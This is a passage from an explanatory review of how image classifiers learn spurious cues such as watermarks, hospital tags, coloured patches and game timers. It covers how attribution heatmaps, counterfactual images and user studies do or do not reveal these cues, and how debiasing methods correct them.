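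Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a spurious cue that they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded wide photographs by repeating the pixels along the edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky, and in one group of heatmaps the relevance was in the padding. Changing the padding method considerably changed the network's output for aeroplanes, although the network did not depend mainly on the padding.

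### A re-test with watermarked cats and dogs

The horse tag became a standard example of what heatmaps can reveal. Clark and colleagues point out that the example rests on two observations, that the heatmap marked the tag and that the tag was correlated with horses. These do not show that the heatmap marked the tag *because* the classifier had learned the correlation. To show that, one would need to see the heatmap of a similar model that had not learned it. In the 2019 study, the neural network's heatmap did not mark the tag. This is some evidence, but the network differed from the Fisher vector classifier in its design, its earlier training and the LRP rules the researchers applied to it.

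Clark and colleagues ran this comparison with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made a translucent watermark from a logo and a line of text, which covered about 12% of the pixels, and placed it in the upper part of some pictures. This gave them three versions of the collection:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
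- In the version without watermarks, no picture had it.

They trained 25 small neural networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three versions. They measured AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

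| Trained on | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded data | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced data | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data had learned to use the watermark. They did worst on balanced data, where many cats with a watermark were ranked against dogs without one. If no picture has a watermark, every "dog" score drops, so the ranking changes less. But AUROC measures only the ranking. A network that applies a fixed threshold to the score could still label too many dogs as cats, just as the office model rejected every application after the software update.

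For the main test, Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They explained the networks' outputs with five attribution methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. One LRP variant was the αβ-rule with the settings Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for their image network. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average importance of all pixels in the picture. A ratio of 2 means the area received twice the importance expected from its size.

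The value was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced data. The researchers measured each factor's effect as R², the fraction of the variation in a score that the factor accounts for. R² was between 0.45 and 0.67 for the presence of the watermark, depending on the method, and at most 0.03 for the type of training data. Scores were consistently a little higher after confounded training, but the difference was too small for anyone to tell from a heatmap which kind of network had produced it.

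### Suppressors, novelty and salience

Heatmaps could mark the watermark after balanced training for a legitimate reason. The watermark may be a suppressor, a feature that helps a model only by removing noise from other features. Suppose that dogs and cats differ in the brightness of their fur, *f*, and that a translucent watermark adds brightness *s* to the pixels it covers. A covered pixel of fur then has brightness *f* + *s*. If the model can measure *s* where the watermark covers a plain background, it can compute (*f* + *s*) − *s* = *f*. The watermark is equally common on cats and dogs, so *s* alone can't distinguish them, but the best model still gives *s* a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the weight on the fur.

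A heatmap that marked a suppressor would be faithful, because the model uses it. Erasure tests of faithfulness can't distinguish a suppressor from a spurious cue, since erasing either one harms the model's performance. A reader who mistook the watermark for a spurious cue and tried to make the model ignore it could make the model worse. The networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on all three test sets and needed no correction.

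Clark and colleagues set out what each of several possible reasons for the high scores would predict:

| Possible reason | Expected scores for the watermark | Observed scores |
|---|---|---|
| It is informative about the animal | Much higher after confounded than after balanced training | Slightly higher |
| It is a suppressor | Much higher after balanced training than after training without watermarks | Lower |
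| It is new to the network | High only after training without watermarks | Highest there, but high in all networks |
| It is visually prominent (salient) | High wherever it is visible, whatever the training | As expected |

The copies without a watermark also test the first reason. In the confounded data, a missing watermark indicates a cat as strongly as a watermark indicates a dog. If the scores reflected information, the area where the watermark would have been should have scored highly too, but it scored about the same as the rest of the picture.

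The researchers also compared the heatmaps with the output of a Laplace filter, an edge detector that has no access to the network. For each pixel, the filter adds up the values of the four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, which gives zero in a uniform area and a large result at a sharp edge. These edge maps looked much like the heatmaps, and the presence of the watermark accounted for 0.39 of the variation in their scores. When the researchers used the picture's brightness as the "explanation", the watermark's presence accounted for 0.51.

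They then repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that bright pixels had low numbers and dark pixels had high ones. The pictures still contained the same information, and the networks classified them equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. The LRP formula may explain this, because it multiplies a pixel's value by a weight, so a pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing. Lapuschkin and colleagues had allowed for this effect when they applied LRP to video games with black backgrounds. This effect cannot be the whole explanation, because the αβ-rule uses the same products and still gave the watermark a high score.

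A cue that covers the whole picture gave similar results. In 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five attribution methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, Deconvolution, behaved as a user would want. It gave lightness extra importance in the altered pictures only if the network had learned from confounded data.

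### What the re-test leaves standing

Clark and colleagues used one type of small network, one conspicuous watermark and the default settings of each attribution method. They did not measure how much importance the methods assigned to the animals. The networks relied only partly on the watermark, and a model that relied on it completely might produce more distinctive heatmaps.

Another limit is that the researchers kept only the size of each pixel's score and ignored its sign, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against "dog". The sign can be informative. In Delzer and Bender's heatmaps from a network that had learned to associate a bold watermark with smiling faces, the watermark counts in favour of "smiling" and against "not smiling". There would be no reason for a watermark that acted only as a suppressor to count consistently towards one class.

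The networks trained without watermarks are an imperfect comparison because the unfamiliar watermark still affected their output. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced data and 0.85 on confounded data. A heatmap that marks the watermark may therefore correctly show its influence, even though the network never learned to associate it with dogs. This weakens the conclusion that the heatmaps were largely independent of the model. The edge detector and the inverted colours are better evidence for that conclusion.

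The finding about the horse tag still holds, because it rests on an experiment in which cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car changed the classifier's decisions. The researchers used the heatmaps to choose which edit to try. When an experiment follows the heatmap in this way, a heatmap that wrongly marks a prominent feature leads only to an unnecessary test. A cue that the heatmap misses is a bigger problem, because nobody will think of testing it. If heatmaps favour prominent features, they are most likely to miss faint ones, such as a slight tint. The padding around the aeroplanes is an encouraging exception, because the heatmaps marked it even though plain blue sky has hardly any edges. The researchers then confirmed that the padding mattered by changing it.

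### Removing patches from ImageNet photographs

Attribution can also include the intervention, as in the method that drops a vision transformer's 196 patches one at a time. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the ImageNet validation set of about 50,000 photographs, after excluding 11,221 in which the box people had drawn around the object covered almost the whole picture.

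Their main score divides the highest influence of any patch outside the box by the highest influence of any patch inside it. A score above 1 means that some patch of the surroundings mattered more than every patch of the object. A second score compares the average influence of the patches outside the box with that of the patches inside it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used a similar ratio of averages in 2019 to show that their network relied less on the surroundings than the Fisher vector classifier did.

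Kang and colleagues compared three models with the same architecture but different training. One had learned from labelled pictures. The other two, DINO and MAE, had first learned from unlabelled pictures. DINO learned by training one network to match another's output, and MAE learned by filling in missing parts of pictures. On the 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, the main score averaged 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The way a model learns can therefore affect how much it uses the surroundings.

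The averages were higher, at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84, on the 12,458 photographs that at least one model got wrong. The researchers conclude that wrong answers tend to involve more spurious features, but their breakdown by object size makes this less certain. For the model trained on labels and for MAE, the difference came from objects whose boxes covered at most 80 patches. For larger objects, these two models had lower scores on the misclassified photographs. Their average-based scores were also lower on those photographs across all sizes.

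Some of the high-scoring photographs had watermarks, and the patches under the watermarks were the influential ones. Space bars, ping-pong balls and ice hockey pucks were the highest-scoring classes among correctly classified photographs for all three models. A ping-pong ball may fill a single patch, so a model can hardly classify the photograph without using the player and the table. A photograph labelled "space bar" can look almost identical to one labelled "typewriter keyboard", and the rest of the keyboard is relevant to recognising a space bar. Small boxes may also raise the main score by chance, because it takes the highest value from many patches outside the box and only a few inside. Kang and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an approximate measure of reliance on spurious features.

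Removing one patch at a time can also understate how much the model relies on a cue. If a watermark extends over four patches and any three are enough for the model to recognise it, removing one will barely change the model's output. A stronger test would be to paste the watermark onto photographs of other classes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the car.

### Correcting a model that relies on a cue

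Once researchers have found a cue, they can try to make the model stop using it. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing so. Four of them need group labels, which state for each picture both its class and whether it contains the cue:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of the network, on a small set of pictures in which all groups are the same size.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does badly.
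- P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue. It then sets the activity along that direction to the same value for every picture.
- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. Software edits each picture until the network changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training data with its original label.

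The researchers deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had only 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation, which were used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the class in 98% of the pictures, and each of the two rare groups had eight training pictures. In the asymmetric versions, only one group was rare. The dataset of microscope images of ovarian follicles kept its natural proportions.

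The table gives the mean of the four groups' accuracies, so a network that used only the cue would score 50%. These results use correct group labels.

| Task and cue | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
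| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast (symmetric) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of follicles; their size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Before correction, the smile detector was 94% accurate on its validation pictures, which had the same correlation as the training data, but it did little better than chance across the four groups. CFKD ranked first on six of the nine dataset versions and second on two others, but it made no difference on the asymmetric cancer data.

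CFKD also had more help than DFR. It made four edits of every picture, or about 4,000 for most datasets, and a second network trained on balanced data judged them in place of a human expert. In practice, paying an expert to do this would be expensive. DFR had only 32 pictures on most datasets, all reused from the original training. On the follicle dataset it had 372 and came second. Bender is one of the developers of CFKD, so a comparison by another team would be valuable.

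Group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy. They report no results with SpRAy labels for four of the nine dataset versions, including the symmetric smile dataset, whose cue is a watermark in the corner, much like the horse tag. They conclude that the method struggles with complex cues and very small groups. Finding usable groups sometimes took extensive adjustment, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found them. Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, describe a method for transformers that needs little human labelling and improved both average and worst-group accuracy.

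Even with correct labels, such small rare groups make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. In most of these datasets, a rare group had two validation pictures, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A single picture could therefore determine which version of a corrected network the researchers kept.

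## Hospital tags in X-rays

Most X-rays contain marks that have nothing to do with disease, such as a letter for the patient's left or right side, the hospital's name, or the wires of a heart monitor. Any of these can correlate with illness in a training set. People who receive a medical model may not know which marks were in its training data, so researchers have used medical images to test whether explanations help someone find a spurious cue they don't already suspect.

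### Cues that medical models have used

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

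In the combined data, the hospital alone is a strong predictor of illness. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUROC of 0.861. This is because AUROC compares pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and in about 73% of those pairs the ill patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. Within a single system, where the hospital can't be used to tell patients apart, the network's AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

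A second network could identify which of the two hospital systems an X-ray came from in more than 99.9% of cases. To test whether pneumonia detectors use this information, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. Networks trained on samples where pneumonia was about ten times as common at one system as at the other did better on internal test data than a network trained on equal rates, but the improvement did not carry over to X-rays from Indiana. Because the samples differed only in the link between hospital and disease, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital. The size of the drop in performance in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The experiment also doesn't identify which marks revealed the hospital. Heatmaps highlighted the side letters, but many other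 areas of the image contributed too.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, identified particular marks in X-rays. They trained networks the way several teams had built COVID-19 detectors, with all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then separates the two classes perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

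Heatmaps often marked arrows, the edges of the image, and the side letters, whose style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose with a letter in the positive source's style and fell with one in the other style. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The explanations led the researchers to a real cue, but they had reason to expect one because they knew how the datasets had been assembled.

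They also warn that testing at another hospital can fail to reveal that a network relies on a spurious cue. The patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative X-rays in both of their datasets, so a network that relied on it would keep part of its accuracy at the new hospitals.

### The skin cancer model and the coloured patch

*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that a skin cancer model missed cancers when a coloured patch was present, and that its decision flipped to benign in 69.5% of the images. Le and colleagues cite this study, but say that the model missed 68% of malignant cases when a patch was absent.

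The patches are colour calibration charts that some clinics place next to the skin. They appeared in 46% of the benign images in a public archive and in none of the malignant ones. Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network, VGG16, on the archive and then pasted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions without covering the lesions. The share that the network recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Filling the same spots with artificial skin had little effect, so the patches themselves caused the drop. When the researchers removed patches from benign images, the network still classified 78.8% of them correctly, down from 99.9%.

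They also retrained the network after replacing every patch in the training images with artificial skin. The new network could not have learned that patches indicate benign lesions, yet pasting patches into the malignant images still cut the share it recognised from 83.9% to 51.2%. The researchers suggest that the patches were too unlike anything in its training data. If so, the first network may also have failed partly because its training images never showed a patch beside a malignant lesion, and not only because of the correlation it had learned.

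Le and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the same archive with five newer networks. The networks recognised between 12% and 42% of malignant lesions with a pasted patch, while their average accuracy was 83% to 86%. The patch doesn't account for all the errors, since their ResNet18 recognised only 57% of malignant lesions without a patch, compared with 37% with one.

Researchers have since described many other cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains, surgical skin markings and the manufacturer of an MRI scanner. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so a network that detects drains will find patients who already have a diagnosis and may miss those who still need one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) treats drains, electrodes and text on the image as spurious cues in an audit of a model's learned features. In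 *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined over 100 features of breast MRI scans and their patients and found that the strongest spurious signals were image orientation and the strength of the scanner's magnetic field. Field strength affects the whole image, so a heatmap cannot pin it to one region. Several cues can also occur together, and in *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that separates the relevant features from more than one cue at once.

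### A network can detect a mark without relying on it

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked inside the network for reliance on hospital text. A vision transformer contains many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the patches of an image that control how much information it takes from them. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice as much weight as the centre. When the researchers erased the text, the head's attention to the lungs in those images rose by a factor of 1.52.

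They then disabled the head in a network trained to diagnose chest diseases. Only 5% of the diagnoses changed, and the changes were about as common in images where the head had attended to the corner as in images where it had not. Disabling three suspicious heads together changed 10% of the diagnoses, again with no significant difference between the two groups.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, and that testing a model's outputs cannot reveal the problem. A simpler explanation is that the diagnoses did not depend much on the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi first found the head in a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, which could not have learned that a hospital's name predicts disease. The head may just respond to sharp contrast. When they erased the text, they measured where attention went, but it would be more informative to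 measure whether the diagnosis changed. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends this kind of test generally, because a cue can be readable from a model's internal activity without affecting its predictions.

### Planting a cue to test explanations

With a real medical model, nobody knows for certain which cues it uses, so it is hard to judge whether an explanation is right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by planting the cues themselves. They used X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates a child's stage of bone development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class:

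- a tag with the hospital abbreviation "MGH"
- a pattern of vertical stripes
- a slight blur of the background, which is hard to see

To check that a network relied on the cue, they took images without it that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class *j*:

```
spurious score = P( decision with cue = j  |  decision without cue ≠ j )
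```

The researchers called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Because this is an intervention, they knew which networks had the fault before they computed any explanations.

They tested three classes of explanation. The attribution maps came from four methods based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. The concept-based method was TCAV, which tests concepts the user defines with example images. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the planted cues and six parts of the hand that radiologists examine.

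The last class ranks training images by their influence on the model's error for a test image. The influence of a training image *x_i* on a test image *x_t* is:

```
influence = − ∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(x_i)
```

Here *ℓ* is the error on an image, ∇*ℓ* is the direction of change in the network's weights that increases that error fastest, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. A training image has a large influence if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that strongly affects the error on the test image. This estimate is unreliable for deep networks, so the researchers computed it on a simpler linear model that imitated the network.

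They compared explanations in three ways. The first was for a user who knows the cue and inspects images that contain it, where the explanation should mark only the cue. The second was for a user who doesn't know the cue and has only images without it. They compared the spurious network's explanations of these images with a normal network's, because the user gets no warning if the two look alike. The third measured false alarms by comparing the two networks' explanations of images with the cue, which should differ.

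### Results with known cues

The researchers scored the similarity of attribution maps with an index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the gradient, the simplest method, and with Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network.

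| Comparison | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: spurious network's map and a map of the cue alone (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue: both networks' maps of images without the cue (high is bad) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: both networks' maps of images with the cue (high is bad) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

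A user who knew about the tag could find it in the maps, and the results for stripes were similar. The maps largely failed to show the blur, even to a user who knew where to look. An appendix gives much higher scores for the blur, between 0.49 and 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison. The researchers don't explain the difference, so the exact numbers for the blur are uncertain, but they consistently describe the methods as failing on it.

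The maps also marked the tag when the network did not use it. For dog photographs, the gradient map of a normal network matched a map of the tag alone with a score of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for a network that used the tag. Clark and colleagues later found a similar problem with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, but it missed the blur. It raised no false alarms for normal networks. To use the training examples, the user had to choose a test image that contained the cue. If the network relied on the cue, more of the most influential training images also contained it.

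### Results with unknown cues

None of the three classes reliably warned a user who did not know the cue. Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference between normal and spurious networks when they compared TCAV scores only for the parts of the hand. A radiologist who tested every medically sensible concept would therefore have had no reason to suspect the tag.

The training examples could even give a user more confidence in a faulty model. A common measure of their quality is the share of influential training images that belong to the same class as the test image, and this share rose in the spurious networks.

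The evidence is less clear for attribution maps. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a user with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with, and a difference between maps doesn't show that a tag caused it. It would also help to know how similar the maps of two normal networks are.

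This part of the experiment also assumes that users who don't know about the cue never inspect an image containing it. In practice, they may have the training data, where the tag could be on every image of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues hadn't suspected the padding around the aeroplanes beforehand, but they found it because it was in the photographs they analysed. The result applies best to a hospital that buys a model and tests it on its own X-rays, which lack the original hospital's tag.

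A heatmap can sometimes point to a cue that is missing from the image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on photographs in which a white corner square indicated a car. The network was 98% accurate on test images with the square and 63% accurate on images without it. On images without the square, the highest point of a Grad-CAM map, a coarse kind of heatmap, was still in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. A network trained without the square rarely produced such a peak. The maps may be faithful here, since an empty corner is evidence against "car". However, a white square in a fixed position is about the easiest case, and a user would still have to work out why the network responds to an empty corner.

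*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the missing cue in the training data instead. In its example, a network had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not mark the patch because the image did not contain it. The method found the training image that had most influenced the mistake, a sheep with the patch, and mapped which of its pixels had mattered, which highlighted the patch. Investigators can use this method without suspecting a particular cue beforehand, but they need a mistake to investigate and access to the training images, which buyers of medical models often lack.

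Other researchers are trying to search many images more systematically. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps by recurring patterns to find cues that vary from image to image, then intervenes on the marked regions inside the trained model. The choice of map affects which cues such a search can find. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, detailed gradient maps marked monitor wires, tubes and annotations that were harder to see in the coarser Grad-CAM maps.

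### Counterfactual images that change a black dot

Counterfactual images could help a user who doesn't already suspect a spurious correlation, because they show a change as well as its location. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by drawing a black dot with a 9-pixel radius at the centre of chest X-rays. They state that 90% of the pneumonia images had the dot, but their published counts (5,413 images with it and 1,526 without) give 78%. Of the healthy images, 10% had the dot.

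They trained a network to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs and then trained two image generators. One generator turns images of sick patients into healthy-looking ones, and the other does the reverse. Training rewards the generators for three things:

1. The edited image stays close to the original.
2. The classifier assigns the edited image to the opposite class.
3. Passing the edited image through the other generator restores the original.

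Another network pushes the edited images to look like real X-rays of the opposite class. Subtracting the original from the edited image gives a map of what changed.

Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look brighter, so a useful counterfactual for a sick patient should darken those parts. The edits changed the dot instead, and the generator enlarged it when turning a healthy patient with a dot into a sick one. In a second dataset, most patients with fluid around the lungs had a pacemaker or other device in the image, and most healthy patients did not. The edits removed the device and left the signs of disease mostly unchanged.

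These images are faithful and easy to read. A doctor who saw a dot disappear while the lungs stayed the same could tell that the model relied on the dot, even without having suspected it beforehand. But like the counterfactual about menu style, the images give no medical reason for the diagnosis. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether doctors would notice the change, and a faint blur would be much harder to notice than a dot in the middle of the chest.

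The usual quality measures for counterfactual images do not reveal the problem. They reward small edits that change the classifier's decision, and erasing a dot is a small edit. The researchers therefore trained a separate detector *d* for the cue and measured how much its output changed between the original image *x* and the counterfactual *x_cf*:

```
Spurious Correlation Latching Score = | d(x) − d(x_cf) |
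```

A score near 1 means the edit added or removed the cue. This measure works only for cues that someone has already identified, because the detector needs examples of them.

### Debiasing the classifier

Kumar and colleagues then replaced standard training with Group DRO, one of the methods Delzer and Bender later compared. Standard training minimises the average error over all images, so a network can afford to do badly on the few sick patients without a dot and the few healthy patients with one. Group DRO treats these as separate groups and minimises the error of whichever group is currently worst:

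```
standard training:   minimise   average error over all images
Group DRO:           minimise   max( error of group 1, ..., error of group 4 )
```

Relying on the dot would fail in the two small groups, so the network has to learn something else. The researchers trained new generators for the debiased classifier.

| | Dot, standard training | Dot, Group DRO | Devices, standard training | Devices, Group DRO |
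|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latching score (low is good) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Change in the classifier's output (high is good) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

After debiasing, the edits changed the lungs and mostly left the dot and the devices unchanged. Accuracy improved in the small groups and stayed similar in the large ones.

The comparison also rules out a possible error in the explanations. Dots are rare among healthy patients, so a generator trained to produce realistic healthy X-rays might erase the dot even if the classifier didn't use it. The generators for the debiased classifier learned from the same images but rarely changed the dot, so the classifier caused most of the difference. DeGrave and colleagues had also used generators to turn COVID-19-negative X-rays into positive ones, but trained those generators without the classifier. Their edits showed what differed between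 the two sources, so the researchers needed further tests to find out which differences the classifier used.

This method relies on Group DRO, which needs group labels, so it can repair a model only after someone has found the dot, though the method's counterfactual images might help someone find it.

### Whether people notice a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

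| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the possible cues and used TCAV rejected the spurious model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods worked for participants who had not been told about the cues. This is a little too pessimistic, because those participants rated the spurious model 3 with an explanation and 4 without one. With maps or concepts, they also rated it below the normal model. However, a 3 is a neutral rating, which would not keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

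An earlier randomised trial by Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, found that people paid little attention to the quality of an explanation. The 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Depending on the group, they saw only the photograph, the photograph with a model's prediction, or both with a heatmap. There were three kinds of heatmap:

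- Strong maps came from the model that made the predictions and mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face and the mouth.
- Spurious maps came from a second model, trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. They often marked the background as well as the face.
- Random maps marked arbitrary spots near the border of the photograph.

Each group had about 83 participants, enough to give a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year between groups.

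| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and strong map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The predictions helped, but adding a map of any kind did not significantly change participants' accuracy or how closely they followed the predictions, which the researchers used to measure trust. Introducing the model as "Pat", a fallible teammate, worked about as well as the strong maps. Some participants noticed the faults, and one described the marked areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others saw that the map was poor but used the prediction anyway because the age sounded right.

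All the predictions came from the same good model, so participants who ignored a bad map and followed the prediction were often making a sensible choice. The trial therefore didn't test whether people can detect a model that relies on the background. It does suggest that a heatmap highlighting the wall is not enough to make most people distrust a plausible prediction. This is a problem because a model that relies on a spurious cue usually makes plausible predictions until the cue changes. The uncertainty ranges still allow for a moderate effect, with random maps reducing agreement with the model by up to 1.5 years.

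A later study found that bad explanations do affect people when the task is to understand the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which 1,150 participants tried to predict a classifier's decisions after a training phase. Participants who saw a map of the visually prominent parts of the image, computed without the classifier, predicted the decisions less well than those who saw no explanation. Such a map can mislead people who use it to work out a model's rule, though those who only want an answer may ignore it.

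Experts don't necessarily benefit more from heatmaps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 118 people without medical training understood counterfactual images better than two kinds of attribution map and trusted them more. Greater trust is only an advantage if the model is reliable, so this result does not show that counterfactuals help people catch a faulty model.

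Warning people that an AI system can make mistakes may help when an explanation doesn't. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI system. Warnings reduced how much of the system's bias they adopted. Such a warning can make people more careful without telling them what to look for. In the trial by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who knew about possible cues still gave the model that relied on a spurious cue a neutral rating when they had only a heatmap.

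## Scoreboards and timers in video games

The models in the X-ray studies label one image at a time, but an agent that plays a video game makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the image it sees next. Researchers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives the screen's pixels and chooses an action, such as "jump" or "move left". The game then returns a reward, often the points just scored. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's network so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely, without anyone specifying which action was right. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy.

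Many games display the score or the time. These displays change as the agent makes progress, so they can be correlated with the right action without affecting it. The correlation is strongest in a deterministic game, which always responds in the same way to the same actions. If an agent always reaches a pit 12 seconds into a level, it can learn to jump when the timer shows 12 without learning to recognise a pit. The confounder is the time since the start. It sets the timer and, if the agent always plays the same way, also determines where the agent is and what it should do. This strategy fails in a new level, or in the same level if the agent starts two seconds late.

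### The timer in Sonic

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found a cue of this kind in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the character runs from left to right. They rewarded agents for horizontal progress, trained them on 47 levels until the agents reached a reward of 5,000, and tested them on 11 new levels. Heatmaps marked the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures. The background scrolls backwards as the character runs forwards, so it also correlates with progress.

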